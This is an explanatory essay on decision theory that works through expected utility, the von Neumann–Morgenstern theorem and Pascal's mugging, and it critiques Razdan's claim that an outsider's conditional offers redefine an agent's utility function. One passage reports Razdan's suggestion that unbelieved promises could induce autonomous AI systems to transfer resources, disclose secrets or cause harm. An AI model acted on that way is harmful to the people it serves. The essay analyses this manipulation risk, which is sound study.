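# Can outside offers reorder an agent's preferences, and what would stable preferences require?

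## What are preferences, utility functions and decision rules?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and desires. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act. It is usually a person, but the theory applies equally to a computer program that chooses between options.

Suppose an agent can have either A or B, and prefers A. A stranger then promises it a fortune if it picks B. The agent hardly believes him, but if it follows the standard rule of decision theory, a large enough promise will still make it pick B. Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail*, a paper on the design of AI agents, concludes from this case that an outsider who can reorder an agent's preferences through such offers has in effect redefined its utility function, the set of numbers that represents what it wants. Has the stranger changed what the agent wants, or only what it does?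 And what must be true of an agent for its preferences to count as stable when strangers can make such offers?

The stranger's promise is a conditional offer, which is a promise of reward or a threat of harm that depends on what the agent does. The other terms are easier to explain with a more ordinary decision.

### Acts, outcomes and prospects

A walker has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. She would rather not carry it on a dry day, but she would rather have it if it rains. The example and the numbers in the table come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

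| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but burdened: 5 | dry but burdened: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The rows are the acts she can choose, and the columns are states of the world, which she cannot control. An act and a state together determine one of three outcomes: she ends up wet, dry but burdened, or dry and free. Her credence in rain, the probability she assigns to it, is 0.6. A prospect is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Leaving the umbrella at home is a prospect with a 60% chance of "wet" and a 40% chance of "dry and free". Taking it is a prospect in which "dry but burdened" is certain.

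An agent prefers one thing to another when it finds the first more desirable or more worthy of choice, and it is indifferent between them when it finds them equally desirable. The walker has preferences among the three outcomes, but she has to choose between the two prospects, so she also needs a preference between those.

Decision theorists require outcomes to be described in detail. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book made the division into acts, states and outcomes standard, wanted the description of an outcome to include "everything that might happen to the person". Thoma's *Decision Theory* also gives a test proposed by James Joyce, under which a description is incomplete if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. In Thoma's example of deciding whether to live on a boat for a year, "Life on a boat, no storm damage" fails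 the test because she would value that life differently depending on whether she had enough money for the year. The walker's "wet" also fails if she minds a soaking more in January than in July. For any agent that cares about money, "B" and "B together with a fortune" are different outcomes.

Nobody works with descriptions this full. Savage called the complete version of a decision a "grand world" problem, and Joyce accepts that real agents solve coarser, "small world" versions of it. He thinks this is rational as long as they have good reason to believe they would reach the same answer in the full version.

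### Expected utility

The numbers in the table's cells are utilities, which represent how desirable each outcome is to the walker. A decision rule turns an agent's credences and utilities into a ranking of acts or a choice. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the act leads to it, and the rule selects the act with the highest total.

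- Taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leaving the umbrella: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

Given these numbers, she should take the umbrella. If her utilities stay the same but a better forecast lowers her credence in rain below one half, she should leave it, because leaving it then has the higher expected utility.

Other rules are possible. A very cautious walker might compare only the worst outcome of each act, and so carry the umbrella at the slightest chance of rain. Someone who compared only the best outcomes would leave it at home even when a downpour was nearly certain. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* first defends expected utility against such rules by arguing that an adequate rule should consider all the outcomes an act might bring about and weight each in proportion to its probability. Under this weighting, even a very improbable outcome counts for something,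 and a large enough utility can make up for its low probability.

If a walker who usually takes her umbrella leaves it behind one day, she may have read a new forecast, started to mind the rain less, or adopted a different decision rule. Someone who sees only what she did cannot tell which.

### Where the numbers come from

The order of the utilities does not determine the decision. A second walker might rank the three outcomes in the same order and have the same credence in rain, but assign utilities of 8 to "dry and free", 4 to "dry but burdened" and 2 to "wet". For her, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it. Unless expected utility theory is arbitrary, the two women's preferences must differ in something other than how they rank the outcomes.

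The two walkers rank gambles differently. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed using such rankings to measure utility. Suppose the first walker can choose between being dry but burdened for certain and a gamble that leaves her either dry and free or wet. Being dry but burdened lies halfway up her scale from 0 to 10, so she is indifferent when the gamble gives her a 50% chance of being dry and free. For the second walker, it lies only a third of the way from 2 to 8, so she is indifferent at a one-in-three chance. In the example, both have a 40% chance of staying dry without an umbrella, so the first walker prefers to take one and the second prefers to go without.

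### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

This way of measuring utility takes for granted that the agent evaluates gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern removed the assumption. They started from an agent's preferences among prospects, with no utilities given, and asked what those preferences must be like for some assignment of utilities to reproduce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states their answer with four conditions, for any prospects X, Y and Z:

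- Completeness: the agent prefers X to Y, or prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, there is some gamble between X and Z that the agent finds exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, it still does when both become part of a gamble that has the same chance of Z instead.

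An agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, such that the agent weakly prefers one prospect to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. (*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth condition, that only the final probabilities of the prizes matter and not the number of stages in the gamble. The encyclopedia treats this as a technical assumption.)

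The second half of the theorem is that the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. This means that if u represents the agent's preferences, then so does any function a × u + b with a greater than zero, and no other function does. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this with temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, so 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10 degrees Celsius, but the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. If we double all the first walker's utilities and then add 3, taking the umbrella comes to 13 and leaving it to 11, so her choice is the same. It therefore makes no sense to call "dry and free" twice as good as "dry but burdened" because one has utility 10 and the other 5. We can say, however, that the step from wet to burdened is as large for her as the step from burdened to free, because that comparison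 holds on every permitted scale.

The agent does not need to do any arithmetic, as long as its preferences meet the conditions. Theorists disagree about whether the utilities measure something real in the agent's psychology or only summarise its preferences. This disagreement bears directly on Razdan's conclusion.

Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very unlike each other. It is not obvious that a rational agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Continuity implies that some risk of death is small enough to accept for ten dollars. Many people deny this when they first hear it, yet they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known case against independence. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400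 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the shared 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, many of the same people switch, preferring a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Independence rules out this switch because the removed part was common to both options, and no assignment of utilities to the sums of money can reproduce both preferences.

One defence of transitivity, the money pump, involves offers from outsiders. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If it starts with Z, it will pay a penny to swap Z for Y, another to swap Y for X and a third to swap X for Z, which leaves it with Z again and three pence poorer. An agent that foresees the whole series will stop partway, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a revised series in which even a foresighted agent with circular preferences loses a penny it could have kept. The stranger with the fortune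 does not depend on circular preferences, since his target's preferences can be complete and transitive and also satisfy continuity and independence.

Describing outcomes in full creates a complication. If any difference can split one outcome into two, an agent with circular preferences can always deny that they are circular by claiming that the X it gave up and the X it later wanted back were different outcomes. Transitivity would then rule out nothing. One remedy, which Thoma takes from John Broome, is to count two outcomes as distinct only if an agent could rationally prefer one to the other. Having a fortune and not having one are clearly distinct by this test.

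In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the probabilities are given in advance, as in a lottery with known odds. The walker has only her own confidence about the rain, and someone listening to a stranger's promise has even less to base a probability on. Thoma points out that the theorem also works with degrees of belief, if they are already known. Savage's later theorem derives both the agent's degrees of belief and its utilities from its preferences among acts, provided those preferences meet a longer list of conditions.

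### The stranger's offer in numbers

Let A have utility 10 and B utility 4, and let the agent's credence that the promise is honest be one in a million.

| | Promise honest (0.000001) | Promise empty (0.999999) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | A: 10 | A: 10 |
| Choose B | B and the fortune: depends on the promise | B alone: 4 |

While A and B are the only outcomes on the scale, any two numbers would do as long as A's is larger. The gap of 6 between them becomes informative when a third outcome is added, because other gaps can then be compared with it. For example, if "B and the fortune" had a utility of 16, adding the fortune to B would be twice as large an improvement as replacing B with A.

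For simplicity, we assume that the agent is sure to get whichever of A and B it picks, and that its choice does not affect whether the stranger is honest. We also assume that the agent does not mind a broken promise for its own sake, so B after a broken promise is worth the same 4 as B when nobody promised anything. If it did mind, the disappointment would belong in the description of the outcome, and the lower right-hand cell of the table would need a smaller number.

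Before the stranger speaks, the agent compares option A, which has a certain utility of 10, with option B, which has a certain utility of 4. Afterwards, A is unchanged, but B has two possible outcomes. One is almost certain and has a utility of 4. The other has a probability of one in a million, and its utility depends on how much the stranger promises.

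## How can a conditional offer reverse an agent's choice?

Suppose the stranger's fortune would add r units of utility to B, so that "B and the fortune" has a utility of 4 + r. The expected utility of choosing B is then

0.000001 × (4 + r) + 0.999999 × 4 = 4 + 0.000001 × r

The agent gets B whether or not the promise is honest, so B's value of 4 counts in full and only the reward, r, is divided by a million. A is still worth 10, so B with the offer is worth more when 0.000001 × r is greater than 6, that is, when r is greater than 6 million.

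The same reasoning works for any two options. If p is the agent's credence that the promise is honest, the offer raises the expected utility of B from U(B) to U(B) + p × r, and the agent's choice reverses when

r > (U(A) − U(B)) / p

A more sceptical agent needs a larger promise. If its credence were one in a billion, the stranger could still reverse its choice, but only by promising more than 6 billion units.

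These figures depend on the scale, but on every scale the gain from getting the reward must be more than 1/p times the gain from getting A instead of B. At a credence of one in a million, that means more than a million times the gain. Money may never be enough if each extra pound matters less to the agent than the one before, so the stranger may have to promise something else.

A threat can have the same effect. If the stranger threatens the agent with a harm of h units for choosing A, A's expected value falls from 10 to 10 − p × h, and the agent switches to B when h is greater than 6 million. Unlike the promise, the threat leaves the agent worse off by its own estimate, because the best it can now expect is the 4 it gets from B. After the promise, the agent can still have A for 10, and it chooses B because it expects more than 10 from it.

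### From Pascal's mugging to Razdan's argument

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that everyone should wager for God, because salvation is infinitely good and even a tiny chance of an infinite good has infinite expected utility. In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) asked whether a finite stake could have the same effect. He imagined someone who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the number in the threat, is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high.

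Yudkowsky considered an agent that sets its initial credences by Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that specifies it. The mugger's story is complicated, so it starts with a very low probability. But making the number of victims vastly larger takes only a few more symbols, which lowers the probability far less than it raises the stakes. Yudkowsky expected a person to laugh off the threat, but he worried that an AI built to calculate this way would not. He said he had no satisfactory solution.

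Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaced the threat with a promise. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, which at that probability would be worth twice what Pascal gives up. But the wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal doubts that the man has 20,000, so he lowers his estimate and refuses.

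The mugger next claims to have magical powers and offers happy days of life instead of money. Pascal places no upper limit on the value of these days, and he counts 2,000 of them as exactly twice as good as 1,000. Before naming a number, the mugger asks how likely it is that he has such powers and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion. He values the money in his wallet at one happy day, so by the reversal condition any promise of more than 10 quadrillion days is enough. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal calculates that he would gain an expected 100 days in exchange for the equivalent of one, so he hands over the wallet.

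By asking first, the mugger gets Pascal to state a single credence that covers every promise, and he can then raise the reward without lowering that credence. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story with a gang that asks each victim about his utility function and his trust in them, then offers just enough to make the deal attractive. A friend warns Pascal that he will lose his wallet again tomorrow, but Pascal is delighted at the prospect of another expected gain and says he does not expect his utility function to change overnight.

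Razdan posted his paper as a preprint in January 2026, and it has since appeared as an IEEE conference paper. Its argument has the same structure. An agent can walk away, which has a utility of 0, or perform an act X that leads to a bad outcome with negative utility U(Od). An exploiter promises a reward R for doing X. With credence p in the promise, the expected utility of X becomes

p × U(R) + U(Od)

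The exploiter can make this positive by choosing a large enough U(R). This is the reversal condition with A at 0 and B below 0. Razdan adds that the exploiter never has to deliver anything, so the method requires almost no resources. He suggests that it could induce an autonomous system to transfer resources, disclose secrets or cause physical harm. He supports this with the formula and reports no experiment.

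Yudkowsky and Bostrom both present the mugging as a problem about how much influence tiny probabilities should have. Razdan goes further and explicitly equates reordering an agent's preferences with redefining its utility function, which is not an established view among decision theorists.

### Inverting a whole ranking

Razdan states his claim about reordering for two options at a time, but the method works for any number. Suppose the agent also has an option C with a utility of 1, and the stranger makes separate promises for B and C. The agent gives each promise a credence of one in a million.

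| Option | Utility without an offer | Utility the promise would add | Expected utility with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | none | 10 |
| B | 4 | 8 million | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| C | 1 | 13 million | 1 + 13 = 14 |

The agent ranked A above B and B above C, and it now ranks them in the opposite order. The stranger could have produced any other order the same way. To work out how much to offer for each option, he decides what expected utility it should have, subtracts the utility it already has, and divides the difference by the agent's credence. For example, raising C from 1 to 14 means adding 13, so with a credence of one in a million he has to offer 13 million.

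If he only wants the agent to choose C, a single promise of more than 9 million is enough. The promise for B matters only if C becomes unavailable and the agent must take its second choice.

Anyone else can reverse the choice again. If a second stranger, whom the agent trusts just as little, promises 5 million for choosing A, A's value rises to 15 and it ranks first again. The first stranger can then raise his own promise, and the agent will choose whichever option the last person to speak wants, as long as that person promises enough.

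### What the reversal depends on

The offer works only if the agent maximises expected utility and weights even a one-in-a-million chance by its probability. There must also be an outcome good enough to promise. If we measure utility by gambles, an outcome has a utility of 6,000,004 when the agent is indifferent between A for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of that outcome, with B otherwise. An agent that would turn down every such gamble, whatever the prize, has no outcome that high on its scale, so a promise at these odds would not reverse its choice. A stranger can be sure of finding a large enough promise for every agent and every positive credence only if utility has no upper limit. For threats, utility must have no lower limit.

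The calculation also assumes that the reward adds to the value of B. This holds for Bostrom's Pascal, who simply adds up happy days, but other rewards may not combine with B in this way. Suppose B would leave the agent blind, and the stranger promises it a great collection of paintings. The collection might be worth a lot to the agent otherwise, but it adds little to B. The utility of B and the reward together has to be high, since the agent would get both.

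Refusing must not offer the same chance of the reward. If the agent's credence that it will get the reward is p when it chooses B and q when it chooses A, the reward raises the expected utility of both options, and the choice reverses only when

(p − q) × r > U(A) − U(B)

With p at one in a million and q at half that, the stranger has to promise more than 12 million instead of 6 million. If p and q are equal, no promise will work.

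One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths any more likely than paying. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and a third replied that a man who opens with an outrageous lie for profit deserves no such trust. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, turn the first reader's doubt into a defence. They argue that Pascal can discount the mugger's reward if there are many similar, unmentioned rewards he might receive for keeping his wallet. This works only if his credence in being rewarded for keeping his wallet very closely matches his credence in being rewarded for paying. Yudkowsky saw that with stakes as large as the mugger's, even a minute difference would settle the decision.

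Finally, the agent's credence in the promise must not fall as fast as the promised reward grows. Pascal's credence fell when the mugger offered him 20,000 livres. At any credence below one in 2,000, that offer was worth less to him than the 10 livres in his wallet.

Razdan overlooks this condition when he defines "High Utility, Low Probability" problems. In these problems, some outcome has an infinite or arbitrarily large utility and a correspondingly small probability. In his notation, the utility goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero. He infers that the gamble's expected utility is infinite or unbounded, but this does not follow, because the product of utility and probability depends on how quickly the probability falls as the utility grows. The table shows the credence multiplied by the reward for three ways an agent's credence might depend on the size of the promised reward.

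| Credence in a promise of r | r = 100 | r = 10,000 | r = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√r | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1/r | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/r² | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

In all three rows, the credence goes to zero as the reward goes to infinity, but their product grows without limit only in the first. In the second, the promise is always worth exactly 1, which is not enough to close a gap of 6 between A and B. In the third, the promise's value shrinks towards zero as the reward grows.

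The reversal argument still holds after this correction. In it, Razdan keeps the credence p fixed and increases only the reward, as Bostrom's mugger does after Pascal has committed to a credence. The argument therefore applies to agents whose credence stays fixed or falls slowly enough as the reward grows, and Razdan would have to show that a given agent is one of them.

He also writes that an expected-utility maximiser would accept any finite loss to take such a gamble. This is false of a single finite promise, because a finite utility multiplied by a probability is finite. Pascal would give up at most 100 days of happy life for the mugger's offer, though a large enough finite promise could justify any given finite loss.

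Infinite expected utility arises in two other problems that Razdan puts in the same class. In Pascal's Wager, the reward is infinite. In the St. Petersburg game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands tails and pays a prize that doubles with each head. Every possible prize is finite, but there are infinitely many, and each adds the same amount to the expected value. The mugger, by contrast, makes a single offer with a finite reward.

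An infinite reward would give the stranger less control. Suppose B came with a one-in-a-million chance of infinite utility. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between A and B would halve that chance, but its expected utility would still be infinite, so it would have no reason to choose B outright. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, describe this as an objection to Pascal's Wager. The objection does not apply to finite offers. With a promise of 8 million, B is worth 12, tossing the coin is worth 11 and A is worth 10, so the agent does best by choosing B.

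A large finite reward can also achieve much of what Pascal wanted from an infinite one. Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal's audience is finite, so some member of it must have the lowest positive credence in God's existence. A reward large enough to persuade that person will persuade everyone. Similarly, a stranger can persuade a whole crowd with one promise large enough for its most sceptical member, as long as that person does not rule the promise out completely.

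### Honest wages and unbelieved promises

Suppose A is an afternoon in the park and B is an afternoon stacking shelves. A shopkeeper the agent trusts offers a wage for B that would add 7 units of utility. The formula is the same as for the stranger's promise.

| | Shopkeeper's wage | Stranger's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the offer is honest | 0.99 | 0.000001 |
| Added utility needed to reverse the choice | just over 6.06 | just over 6 million |
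| Added utility offered | 7 | 7 million |
| Expected utility of B | 10.93 | 11 |
| Utility the agent will almost certainly get from B | 11 | 4 |

The wage reverses the agent's choice. People take jobs they would not do for nothing, and we do not usually think their employers have interfered with their values. So if something is wrong with the stranger's promise, it cannot be just that the promise makes the agent choose B.

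One difference is in the last row. The agent that works for the shopkeeper will almost certainly end up with 11, which is better than the 10 it gave up, while the agent that believes the stranger just enough to choose B will almost certainly end up with 4. Repetition does not help much. If the agent accepts 10,000 such promises from different strangers, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being honest, there is about a 1% chance that at least one will pay. Otherwise, it loses 6 units on every promise.

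The shopkeeper also has to pay, so he can hire only as many people as he can afford, and he will not offer more than the work is worth to him. An agent that trusts him less may demand more money than he has, and then the deal falls through. The stranger has no such limits, so he can make up for any lack of trust by promising more.

A low probability alone does not make an offer objectionable. In *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two requests for his pocket change. A shifty man promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. A warlord promises to release medicine that would save millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have the same expected value. He would pay the warlord and back away from the man, and he thinks many people would do the same. Some people he asked thought it reasonable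 to refuse both, but even they found it especially strange that rationality might require paying the man.

He says the two cases differ because snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits our picture of how the world works, while the magic would force us to give that picture up. This explains the cases as he describes them, but he concedes that the warlord could be lying too, and might throw the medicine into the sea whatever the weather. The agent would then have to judge her honesty as well as the chance of snow, and a mundane story doesn't guarantee that she is honest.

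Long shots can also arise without a promise. In Hájek and Jackson's example, a donor can either save 1,000 people from malaria for certain or fund speculative research with a one-in-10,000 chance of saving a billion. The research saves 100,000 lives in expectation. If the donor ranks acts by the expected number of lives saved, she should fund it, even at far lower odds if enough lives are at stake. A rule that requires giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain is called reckless, or in much of the literature fanatical. The expected-utility rule is reckless when utility has no upper limit. Many people find this hard to accept, even when no one is trying to deceive them.

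Russell distinguishes the donor's problem from the one the mugger poses. The mugger asks for Pascal's credence and then chooses a reward large enough to outweigh his doubts. The donor is doing her best to estimate how much good she could do, and nobody has chosen the size of the benefit to outweigh her doubts.

This makes Pascal's decision depend on a number that he has little hope of getting right. Russell points out that at a credence of one in 10 quadrillion, a promise of 1,000 quadrillion days is worth 100 days to Pascal. At a credence a thousand times lower, it is worth a tenth of a day, which is less than his wallet is worth to him. The shopkeeper's employee can check whether the shopkeeper paid his staff last month, but Pascal has no comparable evidence to tell him which of the two credences is correct.

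## Does a reversed choice mean a changed utility function?

If the stranger's promise would add 8 million units of utility to B, the agent that would have chosen A chooses B instead. Razdan thinks that someone who can do this at will has changed more than the agent's choices. Razdan writes that "systematically rewriting preferences equates to redefining the agent's utility function". His argument has three steps:

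1. By promising a large enough reward, an outsider can reverse an agent's preference between any two outcomes.
2. An agent's preferences define its utilities.
3. Therefore, an outsider who systematically reverses an agent's preferences redefines its utility function.

Razdan supports the second step by saying that utilities are "defined relationally", and in one sense this is right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory explains, we can determine an option's utility only relative to the utilities of other options. If an agent's preferences among prospects really changed, the utility function that represented the old preferences would not represent the new ones.

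The problem is in the first step, where Razdan describes a reversed choice between two acts as a reversed preference between two outcomes. The calculation in the previous section showed only that an offer can reverse the choice between acts. Whether the difference matters depends on what utilities are assigned to, which differs among the main versions of decision theory.

### Utilities of outcomes

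In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, agents have preferences among prospects, and utilities belong to the outcomes that make up those prospects. Choosing B was a sure thing, but the stranger's promise makes it a gamble between B alone and "B and the fortune". If the stranger promises 8 million, "B and the fortune" has a utility of 8,000,004 and the gamble has an expected utility of 12.

| | Before the offer | After the offer |
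|---|---|---|
| A for certain (10) or B for certain (4) | prefers A | prefers A |
| A for certain (10) or the gamble (12) | prefers the gamble | prefers the gamble |
| B for certain (4) or the gamble (12) | prefers the gamble | prefers the gamble |
| What choosing B leads to | B for certain | the gamble |

Only the last row changes. The agent would have taken this gamble over A even before the stranger came along, had anybody offered it, because the utility of 8,000,004 for "B and the fortune" describes which gambles on it the agent would accept. The agent's preferences among prospects are the same before and after the offer, so the theorem gives the same utility function both times.

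The stranger also relies on the old utilities when he works out what to promise. He must promise more than 6 million because the agent values A at 10 and B at 4. If hearing the promise had raised the utility of B itself from 4 to 12, he would not have needed to add a reward. With the reward, the expected utility of choosing B would then be 20 instead of 12.

In Razdan's own formula, too, the promise adds a term for the reward but leaves U(Od), the utility of the bad outcome, at the same negative number. That outcome is just as bad for the agent, which is why Razdan can call the agent a victim. If the promise had made the agent value that outcome, the agent would be getting something it wanted.

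Savage's theory leads to the same result, though it defines an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. Probabilities apply only to states and utilities only to outcomes. The agent ranks every assignment of outcomes to states, including many that it could never carry out. One of these acts gives B in every state. Another gives "B and the fortune" if the promise is honest and B alone if it is empty. The agent ranked the first below A and the second above A before it met the stranger, and it still does. The stranger changed which of these two acts the agent would perform if it chose B.

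Critics think Savage asks agents to rank too much. In the encyclopedia's example, one outcome is drinking lemonade in hot weather, and Savage's theory requires the agent to rank an act that produces this outcome in a state where the weather is cold. A more realistic agent might rank only the options it has thought about, and it might not have thought about the gamble until the stranger proposed it. The offer would then give the agent a new preference for the gamble over A, which is consistent with the preference for A over B that it already had and would keep.

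The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility describes preferences over outcomes as non-instrumental and preferences over acts as instrumental. After the promise, the agent prefers choosing B as a means to a chance of the fortune. Similarly, a driver who takes a longer road because a bridge is closed has not started to like the longer road.

On the usual view, such a driver chooses differently because she has learned something that changed her beliefs. According to Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008), a key idea of the Bayesian approach is that new information affects choices through the decision maker's beliefs rather than his tastes. The stranger's promise also works through beliefs, since it gives the agent a reason to think that choosing B has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing a fortune.

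*A model of non-informational preference change* argues that the usual view leaves out preference changes that come from experiences or psychological shifts rather than from learning. An offer might cause such a change. Someone who spends a week thinking about a promised fortune could become greedier and care less about everything else. That would be a real change in what the person wants, but the calculation behind the reversal gives no evidence of it, because the agent in the calculation chooses B even if its tastes stay the same.

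### Jeffrey's desirabilities

Richard Jeffrey's theory, an influential alternative to Savage's, offers Razdan more support than Savage's does. Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions and gave each proposition a desirability, which measures how much the agent would welcome the news that it is true. "I choose B" has a desirability, just as "I get B and the fortune" does, so one function covers both acts and outcomes.

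Most propositions could be true in several ways. The desirability of a proposition X is the average value of these ways, weighted by how likely each one is if X is true:

Des(X) = the sum, over all worlds w, of V(w) × P(w | X)

Here a world is a complete description of how things might be, V(w) is its value to the agent, and P(w | X) is the agent's credence in w given X. Schwarz calls V(w) the agent's basic values in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. A world's value does not depend on the agent's credences, because a world can be true in only one way.

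Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a stranger will make such a promise, and a one-in-a-million chance that the promise, if made, would be honest. Its credence that it will get the fortune if it chooses B is then one in a trillion. As before, we assume that its choice does not affect either chance.

- Before the promise: Des("I choose B") = 0.999999999999 × 4 + 0.000000000001 × 8,000,004 = 4.000008
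- After the promise: Des("I choose B") = 0.999999 × 4 + 0.000001 × 8,000,004 = 12

The desirability of choosing B has tripled and now exceeds the desirability of choosing A, which is 10. If "utility function" means Jeffrey's desirability function, Razdan is right that the stranger has changed it.

However, any relevant news changes the utility function in this sense. When the walker from the first section hears a better forecast and her credence in rain falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the desirability of leaving her umbrella at home rises from 4 to 6, but we would not say that the forecaster changed what she wants. Likewise, both lines of the agent's calculation use the same basic values, 4 and 8,000,004, and differ only in the credences.

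Schwarz also shows that if the basic values stay the same, the desirability of one proposition after the agent learns another equals the desirability that the two together had beforehand. So even before the stranger spoke, "I choose B and a stranger has promised me a fortune for it" had a desirability of 12. The agent could have worked out the day before that it would choose B if it received such a promise.

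Jeffrey's choice of scale can make it look as though the basic values have changed. He gave a desirability of zero to any proposition that is certain to be true, since it is no news. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to choose A or B, both before and after the promise. Its overall expectation is then about 7 before the promise and 11 afterwards. Moving the zero to that expectation each time gives the following values.

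| | Before the promise | After the promise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 |
| B alone | −3 | −7 |
| B and the fortune | 7,999,997 | 7,999,993 |

A's value is now negative only because the zero has moved up by 4. A is still 6 units better than B alone. Schwarz recommends using one scale throughout and warns against drawing substantive conclusions from the choice of scale.

*The kinematics of belief and desire*, though influenced by Jeffrey, treats preference change as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, rather than as fixed values combined with new information. On that view, an agent that hears the promise might reconsider how much it wants A. But Razdan would need a reason to think that it does, and the reversal doesn't provide one, because the desirability of choosing B rises from 4 to 12 even if the agent doesn't reconsider.

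### What an observer can infer from choices

Many economists interpret preference as revealed preference, meaning that an agent prefers one option to another if it chose the first when the second was available. Suppose an observer sees the agent choose A on Monday and then, after the stranger's promise, B on Tuesday. If he records only the labels "A" and "B", he will infer that A had the higher utility on Monday but B did on Tuesday, and the agent will seem to him to have a new utility function.

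He mistakenly uses the label "B" for two different options, plain B on Monday and B with a promise attached on Tuesday. A better-informed observer would record that the agent chose A over plain B and then chose B with the promise over A. A single utility function fits both choices. How finely to describe options is a difficult question in general, but a promise that the agent has just heard and acted on clearly belongs in the description.

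The better-informed observer can also test whether the utilities have changed. The table compares two agents that both choose B after the stranger's promise of 8 million. The first has its original utilities of 10 for A and 4 for B. Somebody has raised the second agent's utility for B to 12. Both give any promise a credence of one in a million.

| Situation | Original utilities | Utility of B raised to 12 |
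|---|---|---|
| 8 million promised for B | B (12 against 10) | B (20 against 10) |
| 5 million promised for B | A (10 against 9) | B (17 against 10) |
| 8 million promised for each option | A (18 against 12) | B (20 against 18) |
| No promise | A (10 against 4) | B (12 against 10) |
| The stranger admits he was lying | A (10 against 4) | B (12 against 10) |

Someone who saw only the first situation could not tell the agents apart, but they choose differently in every other situation. Even an economist who considers only choices would therefore have grounds, if he looked at enough of them, to say that the first agent's utility function has not changed.

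Karni shows that, in Savage's theory, choices alone cannot determine an agent's credences and utilities separately. The ranking of acts stays the same if we multiply the credence in each state by some positive number, divide all the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the credences to sum to one.

After the new forecast, the walker's credence in rain is 0.4, so taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 6. An observer could insist that her credence is still 0.6 and say instead that she now cares two-thirds as much as before about outcomes in the rain, and one and a half times as much about outcomes without rain. On this account, being dry but burdened is worth about 3.33 in the rain and 7.5 otherwise, while being dry and free is worth 15.

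- Taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 3.33 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 5
- Leaving the umbrella: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 15 = 6

The totals are the same as before, as they would be for any other act. Savage rules out the second account by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Karni objects that no choice within Savage's framework could test this assumption.

A defender of Razdan could use the same trick and say that the agent still thinks there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that choosing B will bring the fortune, but now cares roughly a million times more about what happens in that case. This changed utility function would fit all the agent's choices, but the defender would then have to say that weather forecasts change people's utility functions too. It also wouldn't be the change Razdan describes. A would still have a higher utility than B alone in every state, because multiplying both utilities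 by the same positive number cannot reverse their order.

### Are utilities more than a summary of preferences?

Razdan's second step, that preferences define utilities, is one position in a dispute about what utilities are. Thoma calls the two sides constructivists and realists. Constructivists see a utility function as just a convenient way to represent an agent's preferences, which is how Savage presented his theory. Realists think it measures a real psychological quantity. Early utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill thought this quantity was pleasure. Modern realists more often think it is the strength of the agent's desires, partly because true altruism would be irrational under a theory that required everyone to maximise their own pleasure.

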